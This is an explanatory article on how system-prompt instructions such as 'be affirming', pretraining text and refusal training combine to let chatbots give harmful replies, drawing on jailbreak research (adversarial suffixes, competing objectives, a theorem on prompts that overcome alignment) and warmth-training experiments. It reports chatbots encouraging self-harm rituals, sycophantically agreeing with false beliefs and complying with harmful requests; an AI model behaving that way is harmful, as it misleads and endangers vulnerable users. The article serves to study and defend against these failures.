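# How system prompts and training data combine to make a language model produce harmful content when its guardrails fail

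## What the system prompt, the training text and the safety training each do

The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) reports that ChatGPT answered a direct request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline. But during a conversation about a ritual offering to an ancient god, it went along with a similar request and encouraged the reporter to continue.

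OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The developer, the company that trains the model, shapes those predictions in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, some of it hateful, violent or dangerous. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant, partly through refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. When the model is deployed in a product, the operator, who is sometimes also the developer, places a system prompt before the conversation. The system prompt is text that tells the model how to behave, and users normally don't see it.

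Even a mild instruction in a system prompt, such as "be affirming" or "match the user's tone", can move the model's replies towards material that refusal training should have prevented.

### Pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the candidate for the next position, which Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, write as p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and calculates again. If c stands for everything that precedes a reply, the probability of the whole reply y₁, …, yₙ is a product:

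p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The context c appears in every factor, so one line near its top can change every word of the reply. The reply's earlier words also appear in the later factors, so a reply tends to go on as it began. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes how Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues used this tendency in 2023. They searched for strings of text that would make a chatbot open with words of agreement, reasoning that a reply that began this way would be unlikely to reverse course.

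Pretraining sets the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. The developer runs the model over the training text (often several terabytes, or millions of novels' worth, according to Science News) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Training usually minimizes the sum of −log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over all the text. The sum doesn't measure whether a passage is true, kind or safe. To reduce it, the model has to predict the next line of a racist rant and the next scene of a horror story, just as it has to predict the next step of a textbook proof. Given the start of any of these, a pretrained model continues it in the same style because it learned from text that did so.

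A model predicts common kinds of text better than rare ones, and developers usually filter out the worst material before training. But filters miss things, and Fredrikson told Science News that a model at this stage would produce plausible internet content, much of it inappropriate. Even a much stricter filter would not solve the problem, because some ordinary knowledge can be used to cause harm. According to the same article, a model trained only on reliable sources, including chemistry textbooks, might still be able to explain how to poison someone.

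### Post-training

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI first trains ChatGPT to imitate ideal responses to a broad range of prompts, written by people or existing models. From these examples, the model learns the format of a conversation in which one party asks and the other helps. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, OpenAI uses reward signals to rate them, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

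OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written account of intended behaviour, and liked by users. The influence of the safety signal therefore depends on its weight relative to the others. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It now believes that this change, together with others, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users against the evidence or their own interest.

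Developers train the model to refuse within these stages rather than in a separate one, using examples in which the assistant declines and low ratings for responses that should have been refusals. They also deliberately ask the model awkward questions and correct it when it answers badly. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Saglam and Kalogerias describe the typical result of safety training as "bimodal", meaning that the model either refuses or complies, with little in between. OpenAI introduced a newer method, safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025, which aims to fill that gap with partial or high-level answers.

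Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Science News that alignment changes how a model expresses things without removing the information about bombs. His interview remark is not a measurement, but the refusal training procedure gives no reason to expect removal. Each update rewards or penalises the model's output, and no step finds and deletes stored knowledge.

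Developers train a model on a finite set of examples, but users can type anything, and Saglam and Kalogerias regard this gap as the fundamental weakness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges the gap and adds that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, if nearly all the requests a model learned to refuse were blunt, it may have learned partly to refuse bluntness, and the same request framed as part of a ceremony or a story would then get through.

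Training a model harder to refuse can have unwanted effects, in the view of at least one developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, warns that even narrow training often has broad effects. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even when this does the person no good. A model trained on that rule might generalise towards putting its own protection ahead of the person it is talking to. The passage presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and offers no experimental evidence for it.

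### What the model receives

Suppose a company runs an app in which people discuss folklore with a character named Wren. The app's system prompt reads: "You are Wren, a warm companion for lovers of myth. Affirm the user's interests and match their tone." A user asks what people used to leave at holy wells, and the model, as Wren, answers that they left coins and ribbons. Later that evening, the user types, "I'd like to leave something tonight. Help me choose."

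The model receives all of this as one sequence, with a marker before each part. The operator's two sentences about Wren come first, followed by the user's question about wells, the assistant's answer about coins and ribbons, and the new message. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's next turn. The application resends the earlier turns with each new message, and the whole sequence is the c in the formula for a reply's probability.

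OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out who writes which part. Its term "developer" can mislead, because it means the operator, the customer who builds a product on the model.

| Part of the sequence | Who writes it | OpenAI's label | Does the user see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's instructions | The company that trained the model | system | Usually not |
| Operator's instructions | Whoever deploys the model | developer | Usually not |
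| User's messages | The user, or a program passing in data | user | Yes |
| Earlier replies | Normally the model | assistant | Yes |
| Results from tools | Another program, such as a search engine | tool | Sometimes |

The system prompt includes both the developer's and the operator's instructions, and in ChatGPT OpenAI can write both. The row for earlier replies includes the word "normally" because OpenAI lets operators insert assistant messages that the model never produced. When a conversation gets very long, the ChatGPT application keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

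Most system prompts contain routine instructions. Lawfare quotes a line from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 about leaving out bullet points and bold type when a person asks for minimal formatting. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline whose customer-service prompt forbids discussing current weather, presumably so that customers don't rely on the chatbot to predict delays. They write that Claude should follow such an instruction, as a new employee would, if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Claude should give instructions less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do.

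An affirming instruction (to be warm, supportive, engaging or in tune with the user) passes that test easily. Many honest businesses want a friendly chatbot, and nothing in the line about Wren suggests danger. Any harm would come from the line combined with a particular conversation that the operator didn't foresee. Under Anthropic's document, Claude should also avoid sycophancy and look after the user's longer-term wellbeing, which provides a separate check. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. But the ranking helps only when instructions visibly conflict, and a request for warmth visibly conflicts with few other instructions.

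Operators can also change a system prompt far faster than anyone can retrain a model. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The company says the edit reduced much of the harm, but gives no figures.

### Three kinds of guardrail

News reports and company statements use "guardrail" for safeguards in different places. Trained behaviour is in the model's parameters, so it stays with the model wherever it is used. But OpenAI acknowledges that parts of the safety training may degrade in a long conversation, so a model that pointed to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide might, many messages later, give an answer that the training should have prevented.

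A safety rule in the system prompt, such as a reminder or a few sample refusals placed before the user's message, is more text in the sequence. The model follows such a rule only as strongly as post-training has taught it to follow instructions in that position, and the rule competes with everything else the operator wrote there, including the line about being warm.

An external filter is a separate program that checks the user's message, the model's reply or both. In their experiments, Saglam and Kalogerias use OpenAI's moderation service, which gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories of harm, such as violence or instructions for self-harm. They measure a reply's harmfulness by its highest score, so a reply counts as safe only if it scores low in every category. The service also flags a text when a score passes a threshold, which OpenAI does not disclose. OpenAI reports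 that when harmful content has got past the filter in ChatGPT, it was usually because the classifier scored its severity too low. Tone is little help in detecting harm, since a polite reply can still give detailed instructions for something dangerous.

Tests of a bare model and of a finished product provide different evidence. A researcher who tests a bare model with her own system prompt learns about trained behaviour and prompt rules. A journalist who gets a harmful reply from a finished product has got past every active layer, usually without knowing which layers those were. OpenAI says its account of intended behaviour describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and enforcement.

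### Two kinds of failure

Trained behaviour can fail in two ways that look identical in the output. The model either recognises a request as harmful and answers anyway, or never treats the exchange as something to refuse. "Recognises" here means that the model's internal calculations separate the request from harmless ones, whatever the reply.

In August 2025, OpenAI described how ChatGPT could reinforce a dangerous belief. A person enthusiastically tells the chatbot that, after two nights without sleep, they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, or might infer that the person is playing, and explore the idea with curiosity. A rule for refusing forbidden requests would not apply, because the person has not asked for anything forbidden.

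Clear examples of a model recognizing a harmful request without refusing it are harder to identify from its outputs alone. The strings that Fredrikson's group found seem to provide some, since the chatbot answers a blatantly harmful request when gibberish is added after it. But the gibberish may also change how the model represents the request. Science News reports that Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University and her colleagues studied a garbled phrase that triggered racist output in GPT-2, an old model without comparable safety training. In the model's numerical representation of meaning, the phrase was closer to racist prompts than to others. Measurements inside the model are needed to settle the question for a modern assistant. The title of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) states that recognition and refusal are distinct inside the model.

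The remedies differ as well. If a model recognises harm and complies anyway, the developer needs to make it refuse even when the rest of the context encourages compliance. If it doesn't recognise harm, more practice at refusing obvious requests will do little, and the training has to include conversations that become dangerous without anyone saying so. Testing has leaned towards the obvious cases. In May 2025, OpenAI said the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. It also checked answers on suicide and health, and promised to add tests for sycophancy.

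A harmful reply can have several causes at once. It might have been harmless without Wren's instruction to affirm, if the model had never learned the dark material, or if the refusal training had included a conversation of that kind. When any one of these changes would have been enough, the causes can't be given shares that add up to 100 per cent. The practical way to compare the effects of the instruction, the learned material and the gap in safety training is to change one, hold the others fixed and measure how often the harmful reply still occurs.

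## Theory: how an instruction can bring out text the model learned earlier

Pretraining text includes advice from cautious nurses and from people who urge strangers to stop taking their medication, and a model trained on it can continue a conversation like either. One theoretical account describes the model's output as a weighted blend of personas, each with a consistent tone and set of values. On this account, a system prompt adds little to what the model has learned and mainly changes the weight of each persona.

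### A blend of personas

The probability of a reply is a sum over the personas, numbered k:

P(reply | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(reply | k, prompt)

The first factor is the weight of persona k given the prompt, and the second is the chance that this persona would give the reply. The weights follow from Bayes' rule. A persona's weight is proportional to its prior (the weight it had before any prompt) multiplied by the probability of finding such a prompt in text that features that persona. With only two personas, the rule is simplest in odds:

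new odds = prior odds × P(prompt | indulgent) / P(prompt | careful)

Suppose that in the training text, instructions like Wren's to affirm the user's interests introduce indulgent characters more often than careful ones. The ratio is then above 1, so the instruction raises the weight of the whole indulgent persona, including how it responds on subjects the operator never considered.

If a model accurately predicts text from many kinds of writer, its probabilities will be close to those given by Bayes' rule. This is true even if the model contains no list of personas and doesn't apply the rule as a separate step.

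Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of an indulgent persona over a careful one are 1 to 99. An affirming instruction multiplies the odds by 10, and each leading message from the user, one that takes the assistant's agreement for granted, multiplies them by 3. With the instruction, the odds start at 10 to 99 and rise to 30, 90 and then 270 to 99, so the indulgent persona becomes the more likely of the two after three leading messages. Without the instruction, this takes five. If safety training lowers the prior odds to 1 to 9,999, it takes seven leading messages with the instruction and nine without.

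| Prior odds | Affirming instruction? | Indulgent weight at the start | Indulgent weight after 3 leading turns | Turns to pass even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 99 | Yes | 9.2% | 73.2% | 3 |
| 1 to 99 | No | 1.0% | 21.4% | 5 |
| 1 to 9,999 | Yes | 0.10% | 2.6% | 7 |
| 1 to 9,999 | No | 0.01% | 0.27% | 9 |

The instruction multiplies the odds by 10 and each turn multiplies them by 3, so the instruction saves about two turns whatever the prior. Safety training that cuts the odds a hundredfold adds only four turns. A tester who sends the better-trained model a single message would see almost nothing wrong, with or without the instruction.

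The rate of harm depends on both the weights and how often each persona would give a harmful reply. Suppose the indulgent persona would give a certain harmful reply half the time and the careful one would give it once in a thousand times. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and three leading turns, the blend produces that reply 36.6 per cent of the time with the instruction and 10.8 per cent without it.

Multiplying by 3 at every turn assumes that each message is independent evidence about the persona. The example therefore overcounts, because in real conversations a user who asks for the same encouragement five times provides much less evidence than five different requests would. It also leaves out the assistant's replies, which affect the odds once they are in the sequence. A gentle refusal is the kind of text a careful persona would write, so it lowers the odds of an indulgent persona, while an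 indulgent reply raises them.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be harmful when harmful content made up more of the earlier conversation (odds ratio 4.7) and when the user's latest message was harmful (2.7). The length of the conversation made no detectable difference (1.04, 95 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.17). This pattern fits the idea that the content of earlier turns matters and their number alone does not. But someone in a crisis tends to keep returning to the same subject, so the regression can't show that the earlier replies caused the later ones.

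### How reward changes the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this method among the main approaches to alignment. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

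where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best possible solution is a standard result:

P_new(reply | prompt) = P_ref(reply | prompt) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other model can do better than this solution, because the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ this solution), and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

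Because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, the trained model can still produce any harmful reply the reference model could, only less often. If a harmful reply and a safe one are equally likely at first, and the harmful one's reward is lower by 10β, training divides the harmful reply's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In a million responses to that prompt, the model would still give the harmful reply about 45 times. In terms of personas, if the reward for every indulgent reply were about 4.6β lower than for every careful one, training would turn prior odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 9,999, as in the worked example.

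In the formula, the system prompt changes P_ref because it is part of the prompt, while safety training acts through the reward. If an affirming instruction makes a rare harmful reply ten times as likely under the reference model, and the reward stays the same, the trained model also becomes about ten times as likely to give that reply. To cancel the effect, the reward would have to penalise the reply more heavily when the instruction is present, which requires training examples that include such instructions.

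All this assumes that training reaches the best solution and that the reward is correct. The limits in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* likewise depend on an ideal reward model. In practice, the reward often comes from a program trained on people's judgements of a limited set of replies, and its scores may be wrong for replies unlike the ones in that set. The developer also applies the reward only to conversations that come up in training, so the model's behaviour in other conversations depends on how well its training carries over.

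When the reward is a weighted mix of signals, as at OpenAI, the weighted signals add up inside the exponential. If a reply loses 3β for safety but gains 2β because users like it, its net loss is β, so its odds fall by a factor of 2.7 instead of 20.

### A theorem about prompts that defeat safety training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture account into a theorem. They suppose that every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and they judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then split the model's unprompted distribution in two:

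P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the prior weight of P₋. Such a split is always possible, so the theorem needs two further conditions. First, the average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before it. Second, the two components must stay distinguishable. For each new sentence in text sampled from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average at least some fixed positive number d.

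Under these conditions, for any small ε, some prompt of at most

(1/d) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. This holds however small α is, as long as it isn't zero. The proof generalises the calculation about turns. Each sentence sampled from P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly eᵈ, so the number of sentences grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. A leading turn that multiplies the odds by 3 corresponds to a d of log 3, or about 1.1.

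Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several common safeguards. If the operator puts a safety prompt before the conversation, the attack length guaranteed to succeed grows in proportion to the length of that prompt, so a long enough attack can still overcome it. If the system generates n replies and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only about (log n)/d more sentences. In a conversation, the attacker must also write more to offset the model's own well-behaved replies.

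They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model with refusal training. Nobody knows how to extract an ill-behaved component from a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to express the negative side of the trait of agreeableness and used sentences sampled from the copy as prompts. As the prompts grew longer, the chat model's output became more like the copy's. From a curve fitted to the early sentences, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the chat model's behaviour, close to the number it actually took. A safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

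The estimate of d was about five times smaller for the pretrained model than for its chat version, which was a less expected result. Wolf and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may lower α while making bad behaviour more distinct and so easier to reach with the right prompt. They leave this as a conjecture, and results for two behaviours in one family of models are not enough to confirm or reject it.

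Even if some prompt can bring out a behaviour, the prompts people actually write may not. Wolf and colleagues estimated d at between 5 and 20 for the behaviours they tested, so each sentence multiplies the odds by at least 148. But those sentences came from a model trained to misbehave. An instruction such as "Be warm and supportive" is common in both well-behaved and badly behaved text, so it may multiply the odds by a number close to 1.

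Another theorem in the paper partly answers the objection by showing that almost any sufficiently long prompt sampled from P₋ will work, so the attacker doesn't need to find one rare string. But an ordinary user's prompt comes close to being such a sample only when the conversation already reads like the bad text, for instance after many turns in which the user and a chatbot have built up a delusion together. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that relies on making bad behaviour rare, but it gives no estimate of how often an affirming instruction does harm.

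### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Why might safety training leave such openings in the first place? Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), proposed two explanations.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" uses the term "competing objectives" to describe how developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. A single reply usually satisfies all three objectives. With some prompts, however, the reply that best follows the instruction or continues the established style is also one that safety training discouraged. The model's response then depends on how strongly training reinforced each objective in similar situations. An instruction to be affirming creates a mild version of this conflict, since a refusal can seem unsupportive.

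"Mismatched generalization" occurs because pretraining covers far more subjects, styles and formats than safety training does. When a request comes in a form that the model handles well but that the safety examples never included, the model can carry it out but doesn't apply the caution it learned from those examples. In the reward formula, competing objectives mean that other signals outweigh the safety signal, while mismatched generalization means that the safety signal is missing or wrong.

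A deployed chatbot can have both problems at once. For example, the user of Wren's app might move from discussing the history of offerings to planning an offering that involves an injury. The ceremonial language may make the conversation unlike anything in the safety examples. Even if the training partly covered such conversations, the instruction to match the user's tone would still favour a solemn reply over an abrupt warning.

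Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used the two ideas to design attacks on leading models of 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and the attacks worked despite the companies' safety training. This supports the explanations, because the researchers used them to find weaknesses that the attacks then confirmed. But the attacks were deliberate, so the tests don't show how often the same weaknesses matter when nobody is trying to exploit them. Wolf and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. The researchers also argued that making models larger would not remove either problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

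### Is a persona anything more than a description?

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a character that the prompt and the conversation specify. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer hasn't chosen an object. Each answer has to fit the earlier ones, and if the player gives up, the model names an object that fits them all. If that last answer is generated again, it may name a different object. In the same way, a model starts with a range of possible characters and the conversation narrows the range, which is an informal version of the mixture account.

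*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) proposes that pretraining gives a model a wide distribution of characters and that post-training concentrates it on one, called the Assistant. In the formal version, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, so hypotheses that predicted the example gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so information in a later conversation can shift it again. For instance, a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests provides overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies.

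Under this account, an instruction to be affirming is also evidence about the Assistant's character. It might suggest a tactful friend or a flatterer, and the developer can't control every association the model learned for such an instruction during pretraining.

A sceptic can accept all of the formulas and still deny that a model contains personas. The formulas hold for any of the countless ways to divide a probability distribution into components, whether by topic, mood, century or character. Wolf and colleagues describe their division as one choice that lends itself to analysis. On the sceptical view, "indulgent persona" is a name for replies that tend to occur together, as "bad weather" is a name for rain and wind, and the name doesn't explain why the replies occur.

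The accounts differ on what happens when training changes one habit. If characters organise the model's behaviour, changing one habit should also change others that the same sort of character would have. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure computer code later expressed a wish to harm people, although the training examples didn't mention such wishes. They also cite work that finds directions for character traits in a model's internal activity. A sceptic can reply that insecure code and hostile remarks have always appeared in related text, so a statistical association is enough to explain the code experiments. Both views might predict the same reply to a single affirming instruction, and experiments that change only the instruction's warmth test the effect of that warmth without deciding between the views.

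Some of the persona account's explanations are also hard to refute. Meaningless strings of characters can make a model comply with a harmful request, though they would not make any plausible character more willing to help. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a fault that disrupts how the model portrays the Assistant. They similarly explain odd arithmetic errors as the model portraying a character badly. Either explanation may be right, but if the theory treats human-like behaviour as support and any other behaviour as a character portrayed badly, few observations could count against it.

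Two of their own tests suggest that the Assistant doesn't account for all of the model's behaviour. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document headed as instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, with no chat format around it. The model always changed the subject at once. A program that only predicted the rest of the document would not be expected to do this, which suggests that safety training also affects text outside the Assistant's turns. In the other test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide whether the model got a maths problem or a harmful task, and broke off before the result. The model completed the user's sentence with the outcome that led to the maths problem 88 per cent of the time and with the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Across many variants of this test, the pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

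Marks and colleagues also suggest that training a model to hold users' attention might produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one works. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if no single persona had that aim. They offer no evidence that this has happened. If it did, training for engagement, and not just a prompt telling the model to be engaging, could change how much weight each persona gets during a conversation.

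In a shorter statement, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. Marks and colleagues add that the evidence doesn't seem strong enough to treat post-training strictly as Bayesian updating. The worked example makes that simplification when it represents safety training as a lower prior.

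### A formula for when a conversation turns harmful

Johnson and Huo (2026) propose a different theory, one without personas, and aim to predict when a reply will turn from good to bad. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026. The theory starts from the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that represent text inside a model. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. Attention, the part of the model that combines earlier text, takes a weighted average of the vectors so far and gives more weight to those that have a larger dot product with the latest one.

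Let B be the average vector for a set of desirable statements, such as "The Earth is round", and D the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". If a question's vector A has a larger dot product with D than with B, the formula predicts an undesirable answer immediately. Otherwise the model begins with desirable statements, and each of them joins the context and pulls the average towards B. If B happens to have a larger dot product with D than with itself, the good statements gradually favour a bad one. The predicted number of good statements before the change is

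n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B / T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

rounded up to a whole number, and never less than zero. The Pᵢ are the vectors for the parts of the conversation so far, and T is a scaling constant. If B·B is larger than B·D, good output can continue indefinitely.

An operator's instruction would be one more Pᵢ in the sum. If its vector is closer to D than to B, it subtracts from the top of the fraction and makes the change happen sooner. The paper illustrates this with vectors of two numbers, A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With T set to 1, a conversation that contains A twice gives n* = 2. Adding two pieces of context at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, lowers n* to 1, and adding two at (−0.2, −0.2) raises it to 4. Context that leans towards D can make the change happen sooner even if it states nothing false or harmful.

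Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models (124 million to 410 million parameters) and three loaded questions, for 18 cases in total. They built B and D from six phrases each and compared the predicted timing with what the models wrote. The formula was right in 16 cases, while always guessing that the bad output would come immediately was right in 13, or 72 per cent. A method with 72 per cent accuracy would get 16 or more right in about 9 per cent of such tests. The method also handled negation poorly, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the false statement.

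Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the published version covers seven models and 21 cases, of which the formula predicted 19 correctly. Johnson and Huo say the larger set includes a model with 12 billion parameters, and they calculate the odds of such a score by chance against a 50 per cent baseline. That baseline favours the formula, because always guessing the same outcome had already scored 72 per cent in the smaller test.

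A more serious problem for the question of guardrails is that the tested models had all gone through pretraining but no refusal training. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the simplified theory can't represent safety training, the main defence in modern assistants, and that the tests used only old, basic models. Johnson replies that these models share the mechanical design of the newest systems. Johnson and Huo accept that training could move B and D far enough apart to prevent the change for particular subjects, but argue that a new subject or prompt could bring it back.

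Their evidence about commercial chatbots is much less direct. Johnson and Huo cite outside investigations in which ten chatbots gave harmful replies at rates from 31 to 100 per cent, and match the general pattern to features of their formula. They couldn't compute the formula for those systems because the companies don't release the internal vectors. They also didn't vary a system prompt in any of their tests, so their prediction about the effect of an instruction rests only on the formula.

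## Experiments that change only the instruction

To measure what an instruction does, a researcher puts the same questions to the same model with and without it. The model's parameters don't change, so everything it learned in pretraining and post-training stays fixed. Any difference in the replies beyond chance must then come from the instruction. Over N questions, the effect is

effect = (1/N) × Σ [P(bad reply | instruction, question) − P(bad reply | question)]

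The researcher estimates these probabilities by sampling replies and counting the bad ones. The count can vary between runs of the same prompt, so detecting a small effect may take hundreds of questions.

This design measures the combined effect of everything that changed. If researchers add a dozen lines about warmth, they can't tell from the result which line mattered. They can find out through prompt ablation, which means removing or changing one line at a time. xAI used this method to investigate a public failure of its chatbot Grok.

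### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied warmth first by fine-tuning five models (training finished models further on a small set of examples) and later by using a system prompt. For the fine-tuning, they took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the facts. They then trained two sizes of Meta's Llama (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten replies.

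Each original model and its warm version answered 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In a regression that controls for differences between models and question sets, the coefficient for warmth is 0.4266. Warmth training therefore multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.4266, or about 1.5, an average rise of 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which fits only the worst-affected models and conditions.

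Ibrahim and colleagues also added statements about the user to the questions. The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, both versions made more errors, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

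*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives results for each model. Qwen did worst. When a sad user stated a false belief, its accuracy fell from 77 per cent before warmth training to 49 per cent after it, while GPT-4o's fell from 89 to 82 per cent. The average effect of sadness also did not hold for every model. It appeared in the Llama and Qwen models, but warm Mistral Small and warm GPT-4o answered slightly better when the user was sad than when the question came alone.

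Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The conversations and the training process are therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors. The control is imperfect because cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth, and GPT-4o needed different training settings for the two styles. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

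### The same warmth from a system prompt

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so those results don't isolate the effect of an instruction. To test that effect, Ibrahim and colleagues used the original models and put the request for warmth in a system prompt. In about a dozen lines, they told the model to talk like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings and offer reassurance. The prompt ended with a reminder to change only the style of communication. An operator could easily write such a prompt for an honest product, and it contains no instruction to agree with mistakes.

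The preprint reports tests of this prompt on the larger Llama and on Qwen, and the published version adds GPT-4o. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and up to 12 in Llama.

The average drops are smaller, especially in Llama. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across the four question sets when the user expressed no emotion. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

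| Model | Warm system prompt? | Question alone | With a false belief | Cost of the false belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | No | 78.07 | 71.71 | 6.36 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 82.52 | 72.17 | 10.35 |
| Qwen 32B | No | 82.57 | 78.81 | 3.76 |
| Qwen 32B | Yes | 78.50 | 69.47 | 9.03 |

The warm prompt made both models more sycophantic, by about 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen. Ibrahim and colleagues measure sycophancy by the errors that a user's false belief adds, so that questions the model would get wrong anyway cancel out. The increase does not show in Llama's total errors, because Llama answered plain questions better with the prompt than without it and did about equally well when the user stated a false belief. When the user was sad, a false belief raised Llama's error rate by 12.5 points with the warm prompt and 6.6 without it. The preprint gives no margins of error for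 these differences, so the result for either model alone is only suggestive.

When the user stated a false belief, the prompt multiplied Qwen's odds of a wrong answer by about 1.6 and left Llama's almost unchanged. This effect is much smaller than the invented factor of 10 used for an affirming instruction in the theory section's worked example, even though this prompt's request for warmth was far more insistent than a line such as "be affirming". The two aren't directly comparable, because the factor of 10 applied to the odds of an indulgent persona, and careful people also get quiz questions wrong. The test questions were single messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect grows during a conversation.

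### Openly harmful requests

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models that agree with more false beliefs also refuse fewer dangerous requests. They gave the original models and the warm, fine-tuned ones requests from AdvBench, a standard set of openly harmful requests. The warm models refused about as often as the originals.

| Model | Refusals before warmth training | Refusals after |
| --- | --- | --- |
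| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama 70B | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 8B | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Mistral Small | 51.5% | 52.1% |

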